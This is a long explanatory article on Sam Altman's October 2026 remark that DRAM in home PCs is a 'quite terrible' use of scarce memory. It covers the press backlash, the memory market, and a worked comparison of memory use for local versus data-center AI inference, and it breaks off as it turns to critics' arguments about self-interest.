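# Sam Altman's October 2026 remarks on memory in home PCs, and the backlash

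## Computer memory, local AI and who makes the chips

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an interview that the payments company Stripe released on October 29, 2026, he said it was "quite terrible" for scarce memory chips to sit in home computers that seldom use them when data centers could keep them busy. Memory had by then been short and expensive for about a year, and OpenAI was itself trying to buy a great deal of it. PC owners objected to the remark, and TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says it's 'quite terrible' to have RAM* led with the retort "He can pry it from my cold, dead hands."

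### Memory in a PC

The chips at issue are dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which most people call RAM. A computer holds the programs it is running and their open files in DRAM because the processor can fetch data from it in about a ten-millionth of a second.

Storage is a separate part, now usually a solid-state drive (SSD), that holds programs and files when nobody is using them. An SSD takes several hundred times as long to respond as DRAM, but it holds far more for the same money and keeps its contents when the power goes off. DRAM loses its contents without power because each bit is a tiny electric charge that leaks away unless the chip rewrites it many times a second.

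Starting a program therefore means copying it from the SSD into DRAM. If the open programs need more space than the DRAM has, the operating system moves some of their data to the SSD and fetches it back when needed, which slows the machine badly. People therefore tend to buy enough memory for the heaviest thing they do with a computer, such as playing a large game or editing video, rather than for average use.

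In 2026, a gaming PC typically has 16 or 32 gigabytes (GB, billions of bytes) of memory, while cheap laptops often have 8. It is hard to be more precise. Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, publishes a monthly survey of its users' machines, and in the September 2026 edition PCs with 32 GB overtook those with 16. Hunt (2026), in *Steam's September hardware survey has 32GB RAM beating 16GB despite sky-high prices*, thought the jump was too big to reflect real purchases in a year when memory cost so much. The next edition gives some support to this, since the share of 32 GB machines fell by more than 5%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops*. Gamers did not remove memory from their PCs on that scale in a month, so it is more likely that the survey reached a different mix of people.

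### DDR5, LPDDR5 and HBM

DDR5 is the standard DRAM in current desktops and many laptops. It comes on small circuit boards called modules, which an owner can unplug and replace. LPDDR5 is a low-power type of DRAM that manufacturers usually solder next to the processor in phones and thin laptops. Servers use both kinds too. Their DDR5 comes on a sturdier module, the RDIMM, which has an extra chip that lets one machine hold many modules. AI servers also use large amounts of LPDDR5X, a faster version of LPDDR5.

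High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside an AI processor in the same package. The maker stacks up to 16 DRAM chips on top of a control chip and runs thousands of vertical connections through the silicon. This design lets a stack exchange 1,024 bits with the processor at a time, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4, while a DDR5 module exchanges 64. A recent HBM stack can move more than 1.2 terabytes (1,200 GB) a second, compared with about 45 GB for a common DDR5 module. HBM also costs more to make, and it does not fit a PC's memory slots.

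DDR5, LPDDR5 and HBM all start from the same kind of wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. A factory builds hundreds of DRAM chips on each wafer at once, then cuts them apart. The industry often counts its output in wafers per month. A PC owner cannot use a finished HBM stack, but the maker could have used the same wafer for PC memory if it had chosen to months earlier.

### The makers

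That choice rests with very few companies. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States together take nearly 90% of the world's DRAM revenue, and China's CXMT takes most of the rest. The table shows their shares as counted by the market-research firm Counterpoint. The figures up to the second quarter of 2026 come from its *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, and the third-quarter figures come from a Korean news story, 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

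| Maker | Country | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 33% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron | United States | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT | China | 5% | 10% | 9% |

TrendForce, another research firm, reports almost the same figures. Its third-quarter numbers, in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), are 37.8% for Samsung, 28.7% for SK Hynix and 20.6% for Micron. Taiwanese firms such as Nanya and Winbond share most of the remainder. They make older types of DRAM and have done well by selling to customers whom the big three no longer fully serve.

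These are shares of revenue, which can differ from shares of chips sold when prices change as sharply as they did in 2026. SK Hynix is the clearest example. Its share fell from 29% to 25% between the first and second quarters of 2026, even though its revenue rose by more than a third. HBM made up a larger part of its shipments than of Samsung's or Micron's, which limited the rise in its average price, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Ordinary DRAM prices rose faster that spring. In the third quarter, SK Hynix sharply raised its prices for cloud customers and regained most of the lost share.

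CXMT's rise is harder to attribute to pricing quirks. Its market share has roughly doubled in a year, and its third-quarter revenue was about seven times what it was a year earlier. 박 reported that Counterpoint nonetheless expects CXMT to lose some share as its rivals ship more HBM4.

### Running a language model at home

Altman made the remark about memory in an interview, as part of an answer about whether people would run AI models on their own computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*.

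An AI company trains a language model over weeks or months on thousands of processors. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it will write. Running the trained model to answer a question is called inference, and it happens every time somebody asks one. With ChatGPT and most other services, inference happens in the cloud, which means that servers in a data center receive the question, run the model and send back the answer.

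Local inference means running the model on the user's own computer. The question never leaves the machine, and the model works without an internet connection. The user needs a copy of the model, which in practice means an open-weight model, one whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download. OpenAI does not release the parameters of the main models behind ChatGPT, so people outside the company cannot run those models at home, however much memory they have.

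With an open-weight model in hand, memory is usually the first obstacle. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and for each token the processor has to work through the parameters again. They need to be in DRAM for that, since reading them from an SSD every time would be painfully slow. The space they take up is a simple product:

memory for the model = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

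Developers commonly publish models with two bytes for each parameter. At that size, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB of memory, more than almost all home PCs have. People who run models at home shrink them by quantizing, which means rounding every parameter to fewer digits. This makes the answers slightly worse, but at half a byte per parameter, the same model needs only 15 GB.

A PC with 32 GB can hold that and still have room for the operating system and a browser. A PC with 16 GB in practice cannot, because the operating system needs several gigabytes and the conversation with the model takes up some more. Neither can hold larger models. A model with a trillion parameters, as some open-weight models have, would need 500 GB even at half a byte per parameter. So people who want to run AI at home have a reason to buy more memory than games or office work require, and such buyers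 were under discussion when Altman objected.

Speed is the other difficulty. If the processor reads all 15 GB for every token, then two DDR5 modules, delivering about 90 GB a second together, allow at most six tokens a second. That is roughly the pace of somebody reading aloud. A single HBM stack at 1,200 GB a second would allow 80, and an AI processor has several stacks. Home users have two partial ways out:

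- A graphics card carries its own, faster DRAM. Most cards have only 8 to 16 GB of it, however, and a model that does not fit spills over into the PC's main memory.
- Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, which makes them much quicker on a PC. They still take up the full space, because the next token may call for a different fraction.

### Scarcity since late 2025

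Memory has been scarce since late 2025, and AI data centers are the main new source of demand. In November 2025, TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) described the makers' stocks as almost depleted. Cloud companies were willing to pay more, so other DRAM buyers had to raise their bids too. AI increased demand for ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. As the cloud companies moved from training models to running them for customers, they built more general-purpose servers alongside their AI servers, and TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reported that they were aggressively ordering ordinary server modules of many sizes. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software, added to this demand because that software runs on general-purpose processors (CPUs) with conventional DRAM. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report,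 gives Counterpoint's figures for this shift. Cloud AI systems now have two graphics processors, the chips that do most of the AI work, for every CPU, down from four. In the Vera Rubin racks of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, each CPU socket comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, as much as about 47 gaming PCs with 32 GB each. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while revenue from the DDR family, which includes PC memory, grew sixfold, mostly through higher prices.

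### Timeline

- October 2025: OpenAI announces letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory supplies to Stargate, its data-center project.
- February 2026: TrendForce forecasts that contract prices for conventional DRAM will nearly double within a single quarter, as the electronics trade site I-Connect007 reports.
- April to June 2026: The memory makers' inventories stand at historic lows, and most of their additional capacity goes to servers, according to TrendForce figures that Evertiq published in September.
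- October 29, 2026: Stripe releases the Cheeky Pint episode. Tom's Hardware picks up the memory remark the next day.
- November 4, 2026: Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Becomes ‘Ram Altman’ On X* reports that Altman has changed his display name on the social network X in response to the mockery, and that he wants the world to make more memory so that people can install as much as they like.
- By mid-November 2026: Altman has also complained that people took the remark out of context.

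## What Altman said on Cheeky Pint

John Collison, a co-founder of Stripe, hosts Cheeky Pint and interviews guests over a drink. The conversation with Altman lasts 53 minutes, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a selection of translated excerpts on a Chinese business site. The show's "Compute" chapter begins at 25:17, after discussion of software bugs, mathematics and teams of AI agents, and the memory remark comes about four minutes into it. The remark does not seem to have been considered a highlight at first. Memory did not appear in the producers' summary of the episode or in 虎嗅网's list of five main points.

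### The passage

After discussing the memory makers' finances, Altman turned to people who hope to run AI at home. The longest quotation of this part is in White (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says its “terrible to have everybody have a*, an article for the games site FRVR. Altman said that many people want to run models locally and assume "that the problem is solved now." They reason, he said, that there will be open-source models (he presumably meant open-weight ones) and people will run them on their own computers, so "we're not going to need all the stuff" in the data center. White added "DRAM" in brackets after "stuff", but Altman may have meant data-center hardware in general.

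Altman answered that, "from a global allocation perspective", it is "quite terrible" for everybody to "have a bunch of the world's limited supply of DRAM" in their own computer, where it is "used 5% of the time." "You want maximum utilization in the cloud", he said, at least in "this very supply-constrained environment". He added that many people's intuition is somehow "the opposite of that."

Tom's Hardware uses that wording, and Holwerda (2026) reproduced it in *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM* on the technology site OSnews. White heard a "very constrained environment", without "supply". The difference is small, but a constrained environment could also be one that is short of electricity. EconoTimes' *Altman Calls for Fuller Cloud Memory Use as DRAM Supply Tightens* (2026) also includes "supply", so Altman probably said it.

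White also reported that, after a mention of Jalapeno, the AI chip that OpenAI is designing, Altman said "we all have a shared interest" because the world is going to be limited in its "silicon capacity". White paraphrased the rest, which was that AI might invent something as important as the transistor or find large gains in efficiency. So the shared interest was probably in getting more computing out of the silicon the world has. That covers processors as much as memory, and it gives no further reason to think that home PCs waste DRAM. It does suggest that Altman thought he was speaking for everybody's interest and not only OpenAI's.

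### The argument step by step

Altman was talking over a beer, and he left some steps out. With those filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. DRAM is in short supply. *He stated this, and market data support it.*
2. The memory in a home computer is in use 5% of the time. *He stated this without a source.*
3. The memory in a data center is, or could be, in use much more of the time. *He implied this and gave no figure.*
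4. While memory is short, it should go where it will be in use the most. *He treated this as obvious and did not argue for it.*
5. Memory that home users did without would end up in data centers. *He left this unsaid.*

**Conclusion:** While memory is short, putting it in home computers instead of data centers is a bad use of the world's supply.

If Altman's 5% figure were exactly right, and data centers kept their memory busy around the clock, one gigabyte there would be in use for as many hours as 20 gigabytes in people's homes. EconoTimes noted that Altman did not explain how he measured the figure. His phrase "of the time" suggests a share of hours, not a share of the gigabytes in the machine, and the two can differ widely for the same PC.

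Altman gave some indirect support for premise 3 elsewhere in the interview. In 虎嗅网's excerpts, he said that the amount of computing a person can usefully use on a single problem is growing exponentially. A few years ago it was hard to get real help from an AI by spending more than a dollar on a question, whereas a user can now run 10,000 teams of agents at once. OpenAI spent about $10 million on computing for one proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. This growth makes it plausible that data centers would use any memory they got, but demand for computing doesn't show how busy the memory is, and Altman gave no measurement of that.

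Premise 4 is a value judgment that every hour of use is worth the same, whether it is spent editing a family video or answering strangers' questions. Someone who cares much more about editing the video can accept every number in the argument and still reject the conclusion.

Without premise 5, the argument shows only that home memory is often idle. The present arrangement is bad only if a better one is available, in which data centers get the memory that PC owners give up. Whether they would get it depends on factories and contracts, and Altman did not discuss that question in this passage.

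Altman's argument also doesn't fully match the belief he was answering, which Tom's Hardware described as the assumption that people can run AI on computers "they may already own or want to build." Owning a computer and building one are different cases. The argument applies directly to someone who orders an extra 64 GB for a new PC so that it can hold a large model, because this person is adding to demand during a shortage, and the extra memory will be idle whenever they are not using the model.

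Someone who already has a gaming PC with 32 GB of memory can run a model that fits without buying any more. Their memory is then in use for more of the day, which is an improvement by Altman's own standard. So his argument counts against buying memory for home AI, but hardly at all against running AI on memory that people already have.

It also doesn't refute the believers' hope that data centers will need less memory. If enough people ran models on the PCs they already own, data centers would have fewer queries to process. Altman can fairly say that this works only for models that fit on existing PCs. Every household that wants a larger model has to buy memory to hold its own copy.

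### The narrow and the broad reading

People have interpreted the passage in two ways. The narrow reading is that buying memory to run AI at home is wasteful while supply is short. The broad reading is that memory in PCs is wasteful regardless of how the owner uses it or how much is available. A gamer who has never run a language model has reason to object only to the broad claim.

The context favors the narrow reading. Altman had just brought up local inference, and the people with the opposite intuition are most naturally the ones he had just described, who expect home AI to relieve the data centers. The cloud comparison also fits this reading, because a person can ask a model a question at home or in the cloud, so it makes sense to compare how well each uses its memory. He said nothing about moving people's games or spreadsheets to the cloud. He also made his claim conditional, saying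 it applied "if you're trying to deal with" a constrained supply.

The "quite terrible" sentence favors the broad reading because nothing in it is about AI. Altman said "everybody", although few people run models at home, and he spoke of people having memory rather than buying more. The 5%, whatever it measures, seems to describe the ordinary use of ordinary PCs. The phrase "limited supply" barely narrows the meaning, since the supply of anything is limited, and the real condition of scarcity comes in the next sentence.

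Taken literally, his remark falls between these readings. He said that during a shortage, the memory in home computers generally is in the wrong place. Unlike the narrow reading, this includes gamers' PCs, but it would stop being true once memory was plentiful. He probably had home AI in mind, but the reason he gave applies much more widely. If the problem with a PC bought for AI is that it sits idle, a gaming PC that is switched off while its owner is at work has the same problem. Gamers who felt that he was talking about them therefore understood his reasoning well enough, even if he wasn't trying to answer them.

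There is very little support for the part of the broad reading that applies even without a shortage. Altman also rejected it after the backlash, saying everyone should "be able to buy a lot of RAM", according to GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy a*. A clarification made after criticism is weak evidence of what someone originally meant, but this one agrees with the condition he had already put on the remark.

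On either reading, Altman was judging how the world's memory is distributed. He did not propose rationing it or stopping anyone from buying it.

### The headlines

Most outlets left home AI out of their headlines, and several also left out the shortage. Tom's Hardware, whose story others followed, ran a headline with the words "'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM" and a second half about data centers offering better utilization. Someone who read only the headline would take the remark in its broad sense. The article's opening did mention local inference, but it reported that Altman had called local inference terrible "and, by extension," the DRAM in people's homes. In the quotation, he called the idle DRAM terrible and criticized local inference only by implication.

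TechRadar's *'He can pry it from my cold, dead hands'* kept the detail that AI data centers don't have enough memory. But the headline describes Altman as finding it terrible "that you're using RAM in your PC", when his complaint was that people mostly aren't using it.

Windows Central published the angriest version, *You don't hate him enough*. It called Altman a sociopath in the headline and included the Xbox among the machines it said he objected to, though he had spoken only of computers. It introduced his remarks as "fresh comments about his hatred of consumer-owned compute".

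In the Engadget story *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM*, Moon (2026) turned a remark about global allocation into a personal reproach, although the story's one-line description did mention the world's limited supply. Altman did not say "hoarding" in the passage, but the word was already in circulation. Windows Central reproduced an October 29 social media post that accused him of scolding people for "hoarding memory inside their own laptops".

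Sozinov's *Quite terrible*, on the hardware site Notebookcheck, contains both readings. According to the headline, Altman said that PCs waste the world's limited DRAM, while according to the description underneath, he said that *running AI* on home PCs is a poor use of it.

EconoTimes erred in the opposite direction, reporting that Altman had urged cloud operators to use their scarce memory more intensively. On its own, "maximum utilization in the cloud" could mean that, but the sentence before it was about home computers, and EconoTimes did not quote that sentence's most provocative words. Anyone who read only this version would have had trouble understanding the backlash.

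Of the nine headlines below, a Japanese one gives the best context. In *OpenAI アルトマンCEO「PCに大量のRAMを搭載するのは問題」と発言。ローカルAIより「クラウドで24時間活用すべき」との考え語る*, Taniguchi (2026) reports that Altman objected to *large amounts* of RAM in PCs and preferred round-the-clock use in the cloud to local AI. It is the only headline of the nine that mentions local AI, although it leaves out the shortage.

| Source | Home AI in the headline? | Shortage in the headline? |
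|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | No | No |
| Windows Central | No | No |
| Holwerda (OSnews) | No | No |
| Moon (Engadget) | No | Only as a hint, in "hoarding" |
| TechRadar | No | Yes |
| White (FRVR) | No | Yes |
| Sozinov (Notebookcheck) | No | Yes |
| EconoTimes | No | Yes |
| Taniguchi (GameBusiness.jp) | Yes | No |

Headlines are short, and a writer choosing between "RAM in your PC" and "local inference" will pick the phrase that more people know. Some of the articles also lost the context because of where they began the quotation. Tom's Hardware described the talk about local inference in its own words and began quoting only at "From a global allocation perspective". Windows Central, which credited Tom's Hardware, started at the same place and left out that explanation. Holwerda did the same, and joked beneath the quotation about installing an old type of operating system that could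 not use most of the 64 GB of memory in his laptop. White started quoting a few sentences earlier, at "A lot of people want local inference", so FRVR's readers got the context, along with White's view that Altman objects to ordinary people having any DRAM at all.

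## The case for sharing memory in data centers

On the narrow reading, Altman was comparing two ways of giving the same people the same model. Either each person buys enough memory to hold a copy, or a data center holds the model for all of them. Sozinov described the benefit of the data center as memory that serves users around the clock. A server can also use one copy of the model to answer dozens of people at the same moment, while a copy on a single-user PC serves only one person.

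### One copy, many conversations

A running model uses memory for its parameters and for KV caches. The parameters are the same for every user, and answering a question does not change them. Each conversation has its own KV cache, which stores numbers (the "keys" and "values") that the model has already computed for each token, so that it does not have to recompute them whenever it processes a new one.

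Someone running a model at home needs enough memory for its parameters and a KV cache, while a server can keep one copy of the parameters for all its users and add a KV cache for each conversation in progress. When a user stops chatting, the server can reuse that cache's memory for someone else.

This would help little if people had to wait in line for the shared copy, so servers use batching. On a PC, each pass through the parameters produces one token for one person. A server that batches fetches each parameter once and applies it to every conversation in the batch, so a single pass through the model produces a token for each of them. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives a formula for the traffic. In simpler notation, with W for the size of the model, K for the size of one conversation's cache and b for the number of conversations in the batch, it is:

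data read in one pass = W + bK

The pass produces b tokens, so:

data read per token = W/b + K

If a model takes up 20 GB and each user's cache takes up 1 GB, a computer serving one user reads 21 GB from memory for every token. In a batch of 25 users, who share each read of the model, this falls to 1.8 GB per token. Larger batches help less, since a batch of 50 only lowers it to 1.4 GB, and no batch can lower it below 1 GB because the computer still has to read each user's own cache.

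Serving more conversations at once takes more arithmetic, but AI processors have plenty of spare capacity for it. Singh calculates that an Nvidia H100, a common data-center processor, uses under 1% of its arithmetic capacity when it serves one conversation at a time, because it spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

The way serving software manages the caches saves more memory. Older programs reserved space for each conversation in advance, which wasted 60% to 80% of the cache memory. Current programs allocate memory in small blocks as the conversation grows, which Singh reports cuts the waste to below 4%. A service can also store one copy of the cache for text that conversations share, such as the standing instructions that come before every user's first message.

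### The formulas and an example

Suppose N people use the model, at most a of them at the same time, and the data center runs c copies of it. Then:

local memory = N(W + K)

shared memory = cW + aK

If 1,000 users each run the same 20 GB model at home with a 1 GB cache, they need 1,000 × 21 = 21,000 GB between them. This example assumes that each shared copy in a data center can serve 25 people at once.

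The data center's memory needs depend on how many people are active at once. Suppose each person uses the model 5% of the time, independently of the others. The 5% is Altman's number, though he may have meant it to measure something else. On average, 50 people are active. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so three standard deviations above the average is about 71 people. More than 71 would be active well under 1% of the time. Serving 71 people takes three copies of the model, so the data center needs 3 × 20 + 71 × 1 = 131 GB, about 1/160 of what the homes need.

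People's habits are not really independent. If 30% of the users are active in the busiest hour, the data center has to serve 300 of them with 12 copies, which takes 12 × 20 + 300 × 1 = 540 GB. That is about 1/39 of what the homes need.

| Arrangement | Active users | Copies of the model | Memory | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody at home | – | 1,000 | 21,000 GB | – |
| Shared, independent users | 71 | 3 | 131 GB | 160× |
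| Shared, 30% active | 300 | 12 | 540 GB | 39× |
| Independent users, no batching | 71 | 71 | 1,491 GB | 14× |
| 30% active, no batching | 300 | 300 | 6,300 GB | 3.3× |

The rows without batching show the saving from taking turns alone. With independent users, taking turns saves a factor of 14, and batching saves a further factor of 11. In the busy-hour case, taking turns saves only a factor of 3.3, and batching accounts for most of the saving.

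Local AI does reduce the load on data centers, as some people expect, but in this example it takes far more memory than it frees. In the busy-hour case, the data center holds 0.54 GB per user, while somebody who runs this model at home needs 21 GB. Anyone who buys memory to relieve the data centers therefore buys about 39 GB for each gigabyte freed.

Sharing memory also works on a small scale. With 100 users who behave independently, three standard deviations above average use is about 12 people at once. One copy of the model can serve them all, so the total is 32 GB instead of 2,100 GB. A company could put that in a single machine in its own office. Sharing saves memory whoever owns the machine, although Altman spoke of "the cloud".

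### Do people take turns?

The calculation assumes that people's busy moments often fall at different times. *C2CServe* (2026) offers some support from a three-week record of requests to 89 models at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. One model's peak often fell in another's idle period, so total demand was smoother than demand for any one model. The record covers models rather than individual people, but averaging works the same way for both.

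Over a whole day, though, people keep similar hours. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) covers a platform that runs AI agents on more than 10,000 graphics processors, where requests on weekday nights fall to 17.6% of their daytime level. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found daily and weekly cycles throughout a year of data from another service.

So the factor of 160 is too high. The factor of 39 may be too low for a large service, because it is based on peak demand of six times the average. If the agent platform's daytime and nighttime levels each lasted 12 hours, its daytime demand would be about 1.7 times the average. Demand would peak above that level during the day, but the peaks would have to be very sharp to reach six times the average.

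### How much conversation fits in 1 GB

The example's 1 GB cache is reasonable for a chat and too small for much of what AI agents do. Singh gives the size of a cache as:

cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for the model storing both keys and values. Layers are the successive stages of the model, and heads are parallel units within a layer that draw information from earlier text. Designers can shrink the cache by having several heads share the same keys and values, or by compressing them, but the cache still grows with every token.

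The table uses figures from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) and *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026). The last column is calculated by division.

| Model | Parameters | Cache per token | Tokens in 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 524 KB | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 516 KB | 1,900 |
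| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 328 KB | 3,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 70 KB | 14,200 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 57 KB | 17,400 |

DeepSeek-V3's cache can hold roughly 10,000 English words in 1 GB. But agents read long documents and large amounts of code. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* describes a platform where the median request has 70,000 input tokens. That input would take about 5 GB with DeepSeek-V3's cache and about 23 GB with Qwen2.5 72B's.

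Sharing saves less memory when conversations are long, because each user needs a separate cache that batching cannot shrink. By Singh's figures, the cache for a 128,000-token conversation with Llama 3 8B takes about 17 GB, slightly more than the model itself at two bytes per parameter. If the caches in the busy-hour example were that large, the homes would need 37,000 GB and the data center 5,340 GB. The saving would drop from a factor of 39 to about 7, and with still longer conversations it would approach the factor of 3.3 that comes from taking turns.

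### Measurements of batching

The formulas give only upper limits because real servers have other bottlenecks. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how much batching helps in practice on a server with eight H100s. They ran seven configurations of open-weight models on mathematics and coding problems, both with a constant backlog of requests and with one request at a time.

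With the backlog, the server produced 11 times as many tokens per second on average, but drew only 1.5 times as much power. Each token therefore took 6.6 times less energy, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5 across models and tasks. The throughput figure matters more for Altman's argument than the energy figure, because batching raised the server's output without adding memory.

That comparison still has the single user running on a data-center machine. For *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues ran the same open-weight models on Apple's M4 Max, a chip for high-end personal computers, and on Nvidia's B200, a data-center processor. They measured accuracy per joule of energy, which the table converts to correct answers per megajoule (about 0.28 kilowatt-hours).

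| Model | M4 Max, one request | B200, one request | B200, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 89 | 1,049 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42 | 67 | 1,322 |

With one request at a time, the B200 does only about twice as well as the Apple chip. Batching requests improves the B200's result by a factor of 12 for Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba, and 20 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With batching, the server does about 28 times as well as the home computer on one model and 31 times as well on the other.

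These numbers somewhat understate the data center's energy use, because they cover only the AI processors. Yang and Armour cite measurements from Google in which other equipment, idle capacity and cooling brought the total to about 1.7 times the energy of the active processors. Adding all of that overhead to the B200's figure, and nothing to the Mac's, would still leave a gap of at least 16 times.

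Hardware affects energy use much less than sharing does. Yang and Armour also served identical models, with full batches, on Nvidia's GH200 server chip and on the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with 128 GB of LPDDR5X, the type of memory used in thin laptops. The desktop used about 40% more energy, counting the processor, its memory and the rest of the chip package. So a small machine can come fairly close to a data-center machine in energy use if enough people use it at once.

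Long answers also use more memory and energy in practice. When Yang and Armour let four models write up to 128,000 tokens, the caches filled the available memory and the server could run only 19% to 37% as many conversations at once. The last tokens took two to five times as much energy as the early ones.

### Evidence for running models at home

The best arguments for local AI are about particular circumstances in which the batching advantage shrinks or stops mattering.

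*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) argues that consumer hardware can already handle 70% to 80% of companies' AI work. In its example, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 38 GB. An M4 Max would run it at 10 or 11 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a chat. An H100 would reach about 90 but cost 20 times as much and draw 40 times the power. On these figures, the M4 Max produces more tokens for the money.

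But this comparison assumes one user. If the H100 handles a batch of 25 conversations, each with a 1 GB cache, each pass reads 63 GB. The H100's memory speed of 3,350 GB a second would allow about 53 passes a second, or over 1,300 tokens in total. That is about 125 times the Apple chip's output, enough to put the H100 ahead on both price and power, and each of the 25 people would get answers about five times as fast. Real systems fall short of these ceilings, but which machine is better depends on whether the H100 has enough users.

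Many companies may not have enough work to keep a server busy. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) estimates that one query uses 1.6 watt-hours in a busy shared cloud and 5.9 to 10.3 on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. But if a company buys its own H100 server and keeps it busy 30% of the time, the paper puts the server at 37 watt-hours and the Mac at 19. These figures are calculated, not measured, and the last two contain errors. The server formula actually gives about 16 watt-hours. The Mac formula wrongly assumes that the Mac draws full power while idle, and correcting that lowers its figure to about 8, so the Mac still uses about half as much energy as the server.

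A worse problem is that the scenario assumes the server gains almost nothing from batching. It assumes one answer of about 800 tokens every five seconds, or 160 tokens a second from two H100s. Yang and Armour's eight-H100 server reached up to 190 tokens a second with a single request. The two H100s also have 160 GB of memory between them, but the large models that Leitch ran take at least 200 GB. I would therefore not rely on the figure of two, although a mostly idle server surely wastes power.

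The Macs do much worse on memory, which was Altman's concern. Leitch's hypothetical company needs 174 Macs to handle 100,000 queries a day, with about 89,000 GB of memory in total. Twelve servers like Yang and Armour's would have under 8,000 GB of HBM and about 12,000 GB of ordinary DRAM.

Combining local and data-center models looks more promising than relying on either alone. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the best single model they classed as local could handle 71% of one-question chats and reasoning problems, and that picking the best of more than 20 such models for each question raised this to 89%. They then simulated a day with 80 million queries. Software sent the easier ones to small models on M4 Max computers and the rest to a large model on data-center processors, in batches of 16. If the software routed 80% of queries correctly, the system used 64% less energy than one that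 sent everything to the large model.

Most of that saving comes from using smaller models, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues say. Going by their B200 measurements, a data center could save even more by running the same small models in batches. The mixed system makes the most sense when people already own the computers, because then the easy queries need no new memory anywhere.

In the same study, an iPhone 16 Pro with 8 GB of memory, running a compressed version of the small Qwen3-4B, gave about 1,090 correct answers per megajoule. That is about as many as the B200 gave with a batch of 64, though the B200 was running a model twice the size. The phone was also less accurate, and it was slow, taking 37 seconds per question against 3.5 on the M4 Max.

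Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, can run faster on home PCs than conventional models. Zhao and colleagues, who work at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, report that a PC with a suitable chip can run DeepSeek-V2 at nearly 20 tokens a second, because it uses only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters at a time. Conventional models of similar ability manage fewer than 10. But the PC has to hold all 236 billion parameters in memory, which takes 118 GB even at half a byte each, so these models also increase the amount of memory that sits idle when the owner is away.

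### Memory that sharing does not save

The example assumes that owners could do without all 21 GB in each home. But as with Altman's own argument, only memory that people would have bought specially for AI counts, because a PC needs the rest anyway.

This affects how much memory sharing saves more than whether it saves any. In the busy-hour case, the data center needs 540 GB, about as much as 26 home users would need. Sharing still uses less memory overall if more than 26 of the 1,000 users would otherwise buy the full 21 GB for AI.

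The formulas also leave out part of the data center's memory. Yang and Armour's H100 server has 640 GB of HBM for models and caches, and another terabyte of ordinary DRAM for its conventional processors. Including DRAM in the same proportion to HBM would cut the busy-hour saving from a factor of 39 to about 15. The saving would be smaller still if measured in wafer area, because a gigabyte of HBM takes more wafer to make than a gigabyte of PC memory. Services may also keep the caches of paused conversations so that people can resume quickly, although they can move these to cheaper storage.

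The largest deduction arises because cloud companies usually use the efficiency to run a larger model than the 20 GB one a home user would have chosen. *FengHuang* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3 has almost four times as many parameters as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and that serving systems set aside most of their processors' memory for caches so that they can run large batches.

Suppose the data center in the busy-hour example offered DeepSeek-V3 instead, at one byte per parameter, and people used it for agent work with 5 GB caches. Twelve copies would take 8,052 GB and the caches 1,500 GB. The total, about 9,600 GB, is less than half of what the homes would need for their small model, but far from 39 times less. With 100 users on each copy, which is more realistic for a model of this size, the total would fall to about 3,500 GB, a sixth of what the homes would need. The users would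 also get a much more capable model, which hardly any of them could run at home.

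## The critics' case on ownership and self-interest

*Sam Altman*, a story on the technology site Gizmodo (McKay, 2026), was one of the sharpest attacks on Altman. McKay found an "unobjectionable point" in the remark, since a future utopian society might give everybody access to centralized computing, but thought Altman was really describing "the distribution of resources optimal to him".

### Self-interest

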